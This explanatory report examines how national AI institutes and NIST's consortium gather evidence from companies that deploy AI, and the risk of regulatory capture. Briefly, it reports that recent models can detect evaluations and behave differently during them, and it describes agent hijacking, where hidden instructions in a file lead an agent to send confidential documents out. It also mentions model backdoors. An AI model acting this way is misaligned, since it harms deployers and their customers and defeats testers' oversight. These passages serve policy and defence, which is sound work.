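# How national AI institutes work with the companies that deploy AI: evaluation, consultation and the risk of capture

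## National AI institutes and what they need from companies that deploy AI

A national AI institute is a government body whose main work is testing advanced AI systems. It also develops methods for testing them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and within a year five other jurisdictions had similar bodies. An institute gets access to a model from the company that trained it, often before the public does, and its staff try to find out whether the model could help someone do things like break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.

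Most people encounter a model only after an organisation such as a bank or hospital has connected it to its own records and (often old) software, and has told a member of staff to read the output before acting on it. Much of what goes wrong with AI goes wrong at this stage, where the company can see it but the institute can't. The institute has to ask the company what happened, and in most cases the company is free to refuse. This dependence creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a public body's decisions drift from the public interest towards the interest of the industry it deals with.

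### The institutes and their powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British institute to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute soon after. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and kept the initials, AISI.

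The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint at the time that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The name changed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards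 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Nearly all of the center's agreements and publications predate this change, so CAISI remains the more useful name.

Neither body is a regulator. Araujo and colleagues treat the lack of regulatory powers as a defining trait of the early institutes, and contrast them with the European Union's AI Office, which evaluates models but also enforces a law. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's mandate is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government, sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page also gives the center the job, unusual for a testing body, of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"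 of American technology by foreign governments.

Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release (an earlier draft had said 90), but they do not have to take part. The order cannot be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to a clause quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The White House finalised the framework for these tests in August but did not make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

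In 2026, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, but that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. It also notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

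AISI also has no direct regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence than CAISI. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and feeds its findings into regulatory regimes. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Funding explains some of the difference. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), or closer to a sixth according to Transformer. By November 2026, CAISI also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

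### Developers, deployers, integrators and testers

A developer is a company that trains AI models, such as Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. All three signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026 (Edwards, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, 2026).

A deployer uses an AI application in its own work or offers it to customers. Banks and hospitals are the usual examples, but governments deploy AI too. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, runs a platform called USAi where federal agencies can try out and compare AI tools. When something fails on USAi, GSA and the agencies using it are likely to hear about it well before CAISI does.

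Many deployers hire an integrator, often a consultancy or an IT services firm, to build AI models into their systems. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave one such firm, Accenture Federal Services, an $821 million order for integration work on its War Data Platform. The order covers data operations, connecting tools, cybersecurity and a service desk, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. An integrator of that size sees the same fault at many clients, which no single deployer can do.

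Third-party testers test AI systems that they neither built nor deploy. METR, for example, is a nonprofit known for measuring how long a task AI agents can finish on their own. In slides from March, NIST (2026) lists METR among the organisations that have research or data agreements with CAISI, alongside Scale AI, the RAND think tank and more than 290 members of a NIST consortium. Third-party testers also depend on the goodwill of AI companies. The Associated Press notes that the large companies can limit testers' access or do without their evaluations.

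A company can be both a developer and a deployer of AI. Microsoft, for example, trains models, builds them into its own products and sells those products to other companies, so it can speak to an institute in either role. The role matters because a developer has an interest in tracing a failure to the customer's set-up, while a deployer has an interest in tracing it to the model.

### Testing a model and testing an application

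Model evaluation tests an AI model apart from any particular use. CAISI runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and works with other agencies to look for abilities that would be useful in cyber, chemical or biological attacks. Edwards reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and that developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, so they can hide what the model is capable of from an evaluator. The versions tested without full safeguards differ from anything a customer will use.

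Application testing covers the whole working system, including the data sources, other software, safeguards and the people who check the output. Singapore built a pilot around this kind of test. In the United States, CAISI and GSA signed a memorandum in March 2026 that takes a partly similar approach. Under it, CAISI is to give agencies methods for measuring how AI performs in operational settings, before and after they deploy it (Smith, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, 2026).

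A worked example shows how far apart the two kinds of result can lie. Suppose a company has an assistant that answers questions about customers' contracts and then updates the customer's record. The model is right 99% of the time when it has the right document in front of it. A retrieval step, which searches the company's files for that document, is right 95% of the time. The call to the program that holds the customer records works 97% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and the sum assumes that the three stages fail independently of one another. The chance that a request gets through all three is

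0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.912

so the system is right about 91.2% of the time. In 10,000 requests it fails some 877 times. Anyone who had seen only the model's score would have expected 100 failures.

By the same arithmetic, improving retrieval would help more than improving the model. A flawless model would still leave 785 failures, whereas raising retrieval from 95% to 99% would reduce the total to about 493. The current total of 877 assumes that the stages fail independently. If the same difficult requests fail at every stage, the total could be as low as 500, and if the failures never overlap, it is 900. If a person keeps reading each result before it takes effect and catches four out of five errors, the 877 failures would fall to about 175.

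Even the 99% figure may be too high, because evaluators often try each task only once. This matters for AI agents, systems in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a paper on testing agents under production-like conditions, gives the example of an agent that books travel. Whether it can book a flight is less important than how many of 1,000 attempts succeed when customers phrase the request differently and the airline's system sometimes fails to respond. The paper cites an earlier benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, on which agents that succeeded 60% of the time on a single try could succeed consistently across several tries only 25% of the time.

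### What deployers and integrators know

The best evidence on what happens inside organisations that deploy AI comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had an agent in production or in a pilot, for 30 to 90 minutes each, and ran an online survey of practitioners. The survey received 306 valid responses, and the main results are based on the 86 that concerned systems in production or pilot use. The questions were optional, so some figures are based on far fewer than 86 responses.

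The interviewed teams could describe things that a model test could not have shown, starting with how much error a given use can tolerate. A mistake in an internal draft wastes a few minutes, while a mistake in a request for insurance approval (one of the 20 cases was an agent that prepares these for clinicians) can delay a patient's treatment. Several teams put agents to work among their own employees first, because errors there have less serious consequences and an expert is close at hand, and 52% of the surveyed agents mainly served internal staff. Customer-facing systems had tighter limits, with fixed sequences of actions and compulsory human approval at critical steps. An institute can measure an error rate, but it needs someone who knows the work to judge whether that rate is acceptable.

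Other faults appear when a model has to work with old data and software. In five of the 20 cases, the difficulty of connecting an agent to legacy systems, with their security and compliance rules, restricted what it could do or where the team could use it. Upgrading the model can also cause faults. Teams write prompts, tests and surrounding code to suit one particular model, so the workflow may break when a better one replaces it, even though a model evaluation would show an improvement. One team kept old models running alongside the new ones for this reason.

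Deployers also know what their staff do with the output, or could find out. Human checking was the most common way of evaluating an agent, with 74% of respondents relying on it, and 68% of agents ran for no more than about ten steps before a person had to intervene. The 74% figure comes from only 31 answers. More importantly, it doesn't measure how well the checks work, since a reviewer who approves everything counts the same as one who reads every line. Distinguishing between them requires comparing their approvals with errors found later, and deployers hold the records needed to do this. Pan and colleagues describe direct auditing of deployed systems as follow-up work.

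Two other problems besides legacy systems recurred in the interviews. Seven teams had gaps in their tests and relied on expert review while they wrote test sets for their own task from scratch. Five found that correct answers became rarer as tasks grew more complex, especially where the agent had to combine different kinds of data. The sample is small, but an institute would want counts like these from several hundred deployers, since a fault that turns up in half of hospitals is a better candidate for a new test than one a researcher has imagined.

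Finally, deployers know how much money and work monitoring takes. Interviewed teams said that running even the strongest models cost a negligible amount compared with the wages of the experts the models supported, and that checking was the expensive part. Regulated fields had no public data to test against, and two teams reported spending months collecting and labelling examples. Teams discovered some errors only through their consequences, such as a financial loss. An institute that doesn't know what monitoring involves may well recommend continuous monitoring that no deployer will carry out.

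Much of this knowledge is not in a form that deployers can easily share. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on user feedback, monitoring in production, or A/B tests, in which two versions run side by side. Only 39% of surveyed respondents compared their agent with the software or people it replaced. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reviews an earlier study of teams at Microsoft, which found that teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and only 36.3% had proper mechanisms for evaluation. An institute that asks deployers for data will therefore often learn that no dataset exists, but it can still get the judgement of the people who run the system. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works with NIST, said at a conference in May 2026 that developers may not know all the eventual uses of their models but are probably better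 at measuring a system than many deployers are (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). Her remark suggests that institutes should bring deployers a method of measurement as well as a list of questions.

Pan and colleagues offer their results as qualitative evidence rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is, and there are other reasons to treat the numbers with caution. They found their first interviewees through their professional network, most of the teams were in the Americas, and company policies limited who could talk. The sample also favours successful projects, because a firm that had abandoned its agent would not have qualified. Several of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and both companies, along with Accenture, Amazon and Google, helped fund the research. The teams that named their models were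 using ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which have since been replaced, so the ten-step limit in particular may have loosened. The findings on legacy software and the cost of expert labelling will probably stay accurate for longer than the rest.

### Whether the gravest risks lie in the model

One could accept all of this and still doubt that a national AI institute should work on it. If a model can guide a novice towards a chemical weapon, it can do so however well a bank has organised its document search. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit security holes in software, and the announcement alarmed officials in Washington before there was any record of wide deployment to study. CAISI has $10 million a year and might do better to spend all of it on dangers of that size.

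Araujo and colleagues argue for keeping the institutes' remit narrow, partly because agencies responsible for a sector are better placed to deal with the effects of AI deployed in that sector, while the most advanced models need a dedicated body that can keep up with them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for instance, had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices with AI in them by early 2025. It keeps a database of adverse events and can order recalls, as Rost recounts in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). No AI institute has anything comparable. But Rost adds that none of those devices used generative AI, which is what the institutes test, so the FDA's experience does not yet cover such models.

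For chemical and biological weapons the objection seems to me largely correct. 

The information the model has and can explain matters most there, and a hospital's experience with its booking software adds nothing to an assessment of that. But a test with the safeguards removed measures only what a model could do for an attacker. The help an attacker actually gets depends on the released product's safeguards, which can fail in ways that show up only when many people try to get past them.

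The objection is much weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker can use the deployer's own system as the weapon. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or a shared file. The agent opens the file during its normal work, mistakes the hidden text for an order and, for example, sends confidential documents to an outside address. CAISI studies this with a replica of the Google Workspace office suite, which its staff filled with thousands of realistic files written by language models. It also searches automatically for effective attacks by varying and selecting them over many rounds. According to NIST's slides, security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts.

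The replica shows how easily an attacker can fool a given model. Deployers decide which files the agent may open, what it may send, and whether anyone has to approve the action, and how much harm follows depends on those decisions. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. The interviewed teams put correctness ahead of security and relied mostly on restrictions such as read-only access. CAISI can build a more realistic replica if it knows what permissions companies grant.

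Deployment also provides evidence about how well the tests work. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it, in which case a good laboratory result is weak evidence of good behaviour in use. With agents, a correct final result can also hide mistakes made along the way. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked a flight correctly, and that an evaluator who does not look at every step "won't be able to tell that the agent made a huge mistake". When an agent works in a real office, the deployer, or the integrator that set the agent up, usually holds the record of those steps.

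## Consortia: standing membership for companies

A company joins an institute's consortium once and can then work on any project the consortium takes on, without negotiating each exchange separately. Japan's institute runs working groups with companies, and South Korea's has a consortium. In the United States, NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) alongside the US institute, and it is now called the NIST AI Consortium. Its members include banks, insurers and consultancies, so in principle NIST can use it to reach people who see AI go wrong at work.

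### How an organisation joins

NIST invited the first applications on 2 November 2023 through the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal of official notices. Any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to offer could apply, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). The consortium's purpose was to build a "measurement science" for trustworthy AI, that is, tests and metrics that different organisations can apply with comparable results.

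An applicant sends a letter of interest describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring, and the products, services or data it would use. NIST listed 17 fields of expertise it wanted, from metrology (the science of measurement) and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to psychometrics and economic analysis. "AI system deployment" was among them, so a bank that used AI could apply even if it had never built any. Members could also lend infrastructure or host researchers and workshops, but NIST did not list money as a contribution.

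NIST warns applicants that it won't treat anything in the letter as proprietary, so a hospital, for example, can offer its records of AI errors but would be unwise to describe them there. NIST estimates that the current version of the form takes about five minutes to fill in.

NIST accepts complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis. In 2023 it asked for letters within a month, but there is now no deadline, and staff expect to review new applicants about twice a year. They also screen and verify each applicant under internal procedures, which NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* mentions but does not describe. Foreign organisations may apply, but individuals may not.

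Taking applicants in order of arrival makes it harder for NIST to pick favourites, but it also leaves nobody responsible for balancing the membership across sectors. If forty software vendors and two hospitals apply, NIST may admit them all and end up with many members who sell AI and few who have used it on patients. An institute that wanted a representative picture of AI's faults would have to recruit from the sectors that hadn't applied.

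### What a CRADA lets each side do

An organisation that NIST accepts then signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), the contract under which a US federal laboratory and an outside party do joint research. NIST says virtually any organisation can sign one, and it may offer a separate agreement to the few that legally can't.

According to NIST's guidance on CRADAs, the agency may contribute staff, facilities and equipment but cannot give its partner funds. The partner may pay for some or all of NIST's side of the work. For a company that joins the consortium, the main cost is therefore likely to be its own employees' time, which NIST cannot reimburse. NIST also offers the same kinds of organisation a simpler agreement, which allows neither outside funding nor licences on inventions.

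Rights to inventions and data depend on who produced them and when. Suppose a bank joins a consortium and brings a monitoring program it invented two years ago. Under NIST's general CRADA template (2018), the program is a "Background Invention" because the bank conceived it outside the agreement. If the bank and NIST write a set of test cases together, those are "CRADA Data", which covers all recorded information, including software, first produced in the joint work.

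If the project leads to a better way of detecting the agent's mistakes, the inventor's employer, whether the bank or NIST, may own it. If a NIST researcher invented it, the bank has the first option to license it on reasonable commercial terms, and the licence can be exclusive. The same option applies to joint inventions, but not to anything NIST conceives after the agreement has expired, even if the idea grew out of the same research. The partner must also do its share of the research substantially in the United States, and products based on the inventions and meant for the American market must be substantially American-made.

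The log is the part an institute would most want. NIST can protect a partner's proprietary information, and information the project generates, from disclosure for up to five years, which should make a cautious legal department more willing to share. But five years is a long time in AI, where a deployer may replace its model within a year. If NIST kept the bank's 2026 failures confidential for the full term, other banks might not learn of them until 2031, when few would be running anything similar.

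These general terms assume a single partner. NIST has a separate template for the consortium, which it gives to qualifying applicants. That template may divide the rights differently, since it is unclear who would get the "first" option among nearly 200 members. Having many members also weakens confidentiality. A promise not to publish the log protects the bank from journalists and perhaps from customers' lawyers, but the company that supplied the model may be in the same working group, as may a rival bank. A sensible bank would probably describe its failures to the group only in general terms.

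### The rule that every participant has a name on the contract

A member organisation must name in its CRADA every person who takes part. According to the FAQs, this includes people who help informally or briefly, and people who assist with the research but never deal with NIST or another member. To add someone, the organisation asks NIST for an amendment, and the new person cannot take part until NIST returns a fully signed copy. In July 2026 NIST was also amending every existing member's agreement, and told members it would handle changes to their project teams afterwards.

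The rule is useful because, if ownership of an invention depends on whose employee made it, both sides need to know who was working on the project.

Requiring members to name participants in the contract suits organisations that deploy AI poorly, because the relevant knowledge is spread across their staff. Suppose a working group wants to know how often nurses overrule an AI system's suggestions about which patients to see first. The hospital has probably named someone from its IT department and perhaps a lawyer, neither of whom knows the answer. A ward manager could work it out from the records in an afternoon, but that would count as assisting with the research, so the hospital would first have to add her to the contract. Many hospitals would not bother. A large technology company is less likely to have this problem because it can name a team at the start whose job is to work with bodies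 like NIST.

### From AISIC to the NIST AI Consortium

According to NIST, the consortium began work in January 2024. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, dates the launch announcement to February. About 200 partners had joined by then, according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). Membership later grew to more than 280, or more than 290 according to slides NIST presented in March 2026.

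On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from its consortium's name and called for new members. NIST announced that the consortium would keep some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. In a new Federal Register notice, NIST (2026) presented the wider scope as a mandate of the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration issued in July 2025. The new direction therefore came from the White House, so on its own it is weak evidence that member companies were steering NIST.

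The change has both benefits and drawbacks for deployers. Because they are the companies adopting AI, a consortium that cares about adoption has more reason to ask what happens after a company installs a model. It also has a reason to play down the answer, because a published list of failures in banks and hospitals would not help promote American AI.

NIST has also changed the expertise it looks for, from 17 fields in 2023 to 11 by October 2026. It removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness and red teaming, and added security vulnerabilities. It kept deployment, but also removed human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, the study of a technology together with the people and organisations that use it. Specialists in those two fields would be well placed to find out whether a reviewer reads an agent's output or approves it without reading it. An organisation with such specialists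 can still apply under another field.

### The task groups and their zero drafts

Members do the work in task groups. NIST announced six of them in May 2026 and expected activity to "resume in earnest" that August.

| Task group | What NIST wants from it |
|---|---|
| AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | Tools for judging whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use |
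| Annotation for AI Risks & Validity | A tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in NIST's ARIA programme |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | A ranking of the gaps and open questions in evaluation, with input from many sectors |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
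| AI Documentation Cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and Biological Security | Shared insights on evaluation methods relevant to these two fields |

Under its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), NIST evaluates models and whole systems submitted by outside organisations from any sector. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* sets out the separate contract for submitting a system, which covers the software, the access credentials and the data the AI generates. The task group therefore works on the tool kit, and a company that wants NIST to examine its own system must also sign this contract.

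BENGAL is the only group tied to a particular line of work, government intelligence analysis. NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so that analysts can rely on large language models. Law firms and insurers worry about much the same faults in these models and could gain from the results. Yet no group is devoted to law, insurance, banking or medicine, even though NIST describes "domain-specific application areas" as part of the consortium's scope. A hospital that joins to discuss its own sector would probably end up in the evaluation methods group, which has instructions to collect views from different sectors.

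The group that writes zero drafts may have the most influence on companies outside the consortium. A zero draft is a preliminary version of a standard, made as thorough as possible, which NIST submits to the private bodies that write standards in the United States. NIST then gives up control of the text, and those bodies can revise it through their own procedures. But the consortium's members have already had a chance to choose its definitions and structure, and a committee that receives a complete draft is unlikely to start again.

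A company that deploys AI has good reason to want a say before then. The contract assistant in the earlier example failed far more often than its model did. If the standard covers only the model, the supplier can run the test once, and every customer gets a certificate that overstates how well the assistant works. If it covers the whole system, the certificate is more accurate, but each customer has to pay for its own test. A third version might split the work between the supplier and the customer. A developer, a bank and a consultancy that sells testing would each prefer a different draft, and a small firm that took no part in the discussions could end up bearing some of the costs.

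The documentation cards raise a similar issue on a smaller scale. If their template had a box for the permissions an agent has in the customer's systems, NIST would get some of the information CAISI needs to build realistic replicas of offices. Whether the template includes that box depends on who takes part in designing it.

### Who belongs

NIST's member list, as updated on 20 October 2026, has 190 entries, a few of which are parts of the same university. It includes the large developers, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. METR, Apollo Research and several other third-party testers are also members, as are several dozen universities. Civil society members include the Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the World Privacy Forum.

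Deployers make up a smaller share, but they come from a wide range of industries:

- In finance, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Regions Bank, Mastercard and Vanguard.
- In health, the insurers Highmark Health and Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, and the drug company Merck.
- In farming, Deere and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.
- The Californian utility PG&E, the New York Public Library and the State of Kansas's IT office.

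The integrators include Deloitte, Ernst & Young, PwC, Infosys and General Dynamics Information Technology. Accenture, whose federal arm does integration work for the Pentagon, is not on the list.

By a rough count, two dozen of the 190 members mainly do something other than technology, advice, research or advocacy. Including software companies such as Salesforce and Workday, which build AI into the products they sell, raises the number of deployers, but it still falls well short of the several hundred that an institute would want. No hospital is listed under its own name, and neither is any trade union, although employees check most AI output. Trade associations fill part of the gap. The Bank Policy Institute and the National Retail Federation can speak for many companies that would never join by themselves, and the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center exists so that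 financial firms can tell each other about security threats. But an association usually passes on a position its members have agreed on, and awkward details of one member's failure tend to be left out before then.

Reported membership fell by about a third, from more than 280 to 190, and NIST has given no public reason. The most likely explanation is administrative. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay, and NIST sent it only to those whose CRADAs were still active. Some organisations may have let theirs lapse, or their lawyers may still be reviewing the paperwork. The figure of 280 may also count everyone who had ever joined. Some members may have left because they disliked the new aims, but the list alone doesn't show how many.

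### What the consortium has produced

In the consortium's founding notice, NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent". When NIST changed the consortium's name in 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, and that it had been unclear since the start what the consortium was doing. The article includes no reply from NIST on this point.

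In announcing the change, NIST credited the consortium with bringing organisations together to develop guidelines and standards, and with laying a foundation for AI measurement around the world, but it named no finished guideline or standard. The consortium may still have done a good deal of useful work. Members may have commented on drafts that NIST later published under its own name, or learned things from one another that were never written down. An outsider cannot tell whether this happened or whether the consortium did very little in those two years, though the plan to "resume in earnest" suggests that at least part of the period was quiet.

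The new arrangements are, if anything, less open. NIST's application page describes the consortium as a hub where interested parties can work together. The sentence is nearly the same as one in the 2023 notice, but without the words "open and transparent". NIST says it will give members the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes.

Members can't tell the public much. The amended CRADA limits them to a fixed statement that they are collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science, and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service. The disclaimer is sensible, because vendors would otherwise be tempted to present membership as a seal of approval. Members can share NIST's own posts about its AI work, but they must send NIST the draft of any op-ed or similar piece for clearance. These restrictions also prevent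 a civil society group from reporting that its task group hasn't met since the spring. Because NIST is silent and members are bound by contract, journalists have almost no one who can tell them about the consortium's work.

### Why members may contribute little

The consortium lets a body with a small budget reach many organisations cheaply. NIST pays its own staff and members pay theirs. Negotiating a separate contract with each organisation for each project would require far more lawyers. Through the consortium, NIST gets access to a bank, a tractor maker and a public library, and a way to influence standards that could affect companies that have never heard of it.

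Membership does not oblige companies to give NIST what it most needs. The list of expected contributions includes models, data "and/or" products, so a company can satisfy it with a demonstration copy of its software and an employee who knows about governance. The list does not include regular counts of failures or a promise to report serious ones. A member that does nothing can still receive the list of activities and outcomes, and may see a draft standard before its competitors do. Many members probably joined to listen, but NIST publishes no figures on attendance or contributions, so it is impossible to say how many.

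The active work then falls to organisations with people to spare. Suppose a task group takes half a day a week, a tenth of one person's time. A hospital with two people working on AI would give up 5% of its capacity, and some of its systems would go unchecked during those hours. A developer with 50 people in its policy and standards teams would give up 0.2%, and could send someone to all six groups. The results could favour the developer without its employees doing anything improper, if they read every draft and attend every meeting and the hospital's staff do not.

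NIST could easily make two improvements. It could ask each deployer for a one-page count of failures every quarter, sorted into agreed categories and with names removed. This would take much less time than a task group and provide figures that meetings do not. It could also let members consult their own front-line staff without amending the contract, as long as those staff produced no inventions and saw no other member's confidential information. Neither change would compel a reluctant company to report honestly, because the agreement is voluntary. A bank that expects the count to embarrass it can leave the page blank, and the most NIST can do is end its membership.

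## Requests for information and listening sessions

Institutes have two common ways of asking practitioners what they know without making them members. The first is to publish a request for information, which anyone may answer in writing. A hospital that has not added its ward manager to a NIST contract, for example, can still write to NIST. The second is to hold a listening session, where officials hear directly from a smaller number of organisations they have chosen.

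In both requests for information and listening sessions, officials frame the questions, invite answers and condense the answers into a few findings, which they use to write guidance or design tests. (The EU drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI through a much longer version of this process.) Each step loses information because people answer the questions they are given, many never reply, and summaries tend to keep the points that many respondents share, which officials often already knew.

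### The request on securing AI agents

CAISI held a request for information about the security of AI agents from 8 January to 9 March 2026. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) limited the inquiry to systems that can change something outside themselves, such as an agent that pays invoices, and excluded chatbots that only answer questions. CAISI was interested in three sources of risk: an attacker could feed the model hostile data, as in agent hijacking; someone could have planted a hidden backdoor in the model; or the agent could breach security even without an attacker because it is pursuing a badly specified goal.

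The request contained 24 lettered questions in five groups: threats, security practices, ways of assessing a system, ways of limiting and monitoring its environment, and next steps for government and researchers. CAISI suggested that respondents who were short of time answer nine of them. One of the nine was about how far companies can already undo an agent's unwanted actions, which a deployer is well placed to answer. The nine did not include the question about which documents from a model's developer would help companies downstream, though a bank that buys its agents might care about that question most. CAISI did not ask respondents how many agents they ran or how many security incidents they had had.

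NIST said it would post every comment on a public website without redaction, and warned respondents to leave out confidential business information. The request is therefore far more open than the consortium, whose records outsiders cannot see. But a bank's customers, supervisors and competitors could also read about any failure it reported, so most banks' lawyers would presumably prefer to submit a statement of principles.

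### Who answered

More than 930 organisations and individuals sent comments, according to the docket figure Cybersecurity Dive reported in March. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a digest for the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, counts just over 80 substantive comments. It doesn't explain what qualified as substantive, but the gap suggests that most of the 930 were short or off topic.

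Their digest names about 70 of the organisations that wrote in. These include large developers, many companies that sell software or security products, and about a dozen trade associations. Integrators are fairly well represented, with Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, PwC and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) listed. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank listed under its own name, and no hospital is listed. The list is incomplete, so a hospital may have written in, but the mix of organisations is much like the consortium's membership.

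Answering a request for information takes staff time, though much less than taking part in a consortium task group. PwC, Twilio and Autodesk each answered all 24 questions. A large company can also submit its view more than once. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each sent a comment, and so did the Frontier Model Forum, the association the four founded. Counting these as five separate letters could overstate how widely an opinion is held.

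### What deployers and integrators recommended

The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute jointly asked CAISI for a "nutrition label" for agents, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026). Every supplier would give banks the same basic facts about its product, and additional facts where the use was riskier or more complex. For example, a bank would get more information about an agent that moves money than about one that sorts its post. The associations also wanted CAISI to publish worked examples of secure set-ups, including for agents that deal with another company's systems. They wanted both the label and the examples to be voluntary.

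The label would help banks more than it would help CAISI, because it carries information from the supplier to the customer. CAISI would design the form but might not see the completed ones.

Smaller banks, which tend to depend on outside vendors for their technology, wrote through the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA). Its *Letter to NIST Concerning AI Agents* (2026) proposed a "Know Your Agent" approach, named after the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. A bank should be able to establish which agent is acting, what it may do, and who approved that authority. ICBA also wanted agents in high-risk settings to start with tight restrictions, clear lines of responsibility among vendors, and records good enough for a bank to investigate an incident. This suggests that some small banks doubt they could reconstruct what an agent had done, which matters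 to an institute that hopes to learn from those records.

Among the integrators, BCG argued that the security question has moved from what a model can generate to what a system has permission to execute. Docusign, which sells software for signing and managing contracts, gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without any checkpoint. The agent might have read the contract perfectly, and the fault would lie with whoever let it commit that much money without asking a person.

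These recommendations are sensible, but an institute can get recommendations from a consultant. The comment from M3AAWG, an association of internet, email and hosting providers that works against online abuse, comes closer to evidence from the field. M3AAWG drew on its members' experience with compromised systems to describe deployments in which agents have far too much access and too little containment. CAISI would still want to know how many such systems the members had seen and what proportion of the total they made up.

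### Agreement among people with something to sell

Respondents agreed on a good deal. Many considered indirect prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking, the biggest threat. Two policy research groups cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the AI search company Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum and two security vendors, Elastic and CrowdStrike, therefore wanted at least one fixed control outside the model. For example, ordinary software could block any payment above $10,000, regardless of the model's output.

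The advice is good, given the 90% figure, but it also benefits the people giving it. Security vendors sell these controls. Developers benefit too, because if everyone accepts that a model can't reliably refuse a hidden instruction, more of the responsibility for catching the mistake falls on the customer. Deployers would have to buy the controls and keep them running, and few of them wrote in.

Companies' interests are even clearer in the debate about giving agents a verifiable identity. Okta, which sells identity services, wants agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, proposes a naming system for agents based on domains. Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that every other firm would have to build to whichever design NIST picked, so the winner would gain a lasting advantage. They don't think capture is a serious problem here for now, because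 the comments came from companies in many parts of the market and no single group could dictate the result. But that variety is a better safeguard against any one company's influence than against interests that all the vendors share, such as selling more controls.

Wallsten and Oh Lam also say that only one respondent, a small developers' association called ACT, directly raised the effect on competition. TechNet, a much larger technology association, came close by asking for identity systems that work together so they don't lock out newcomers.

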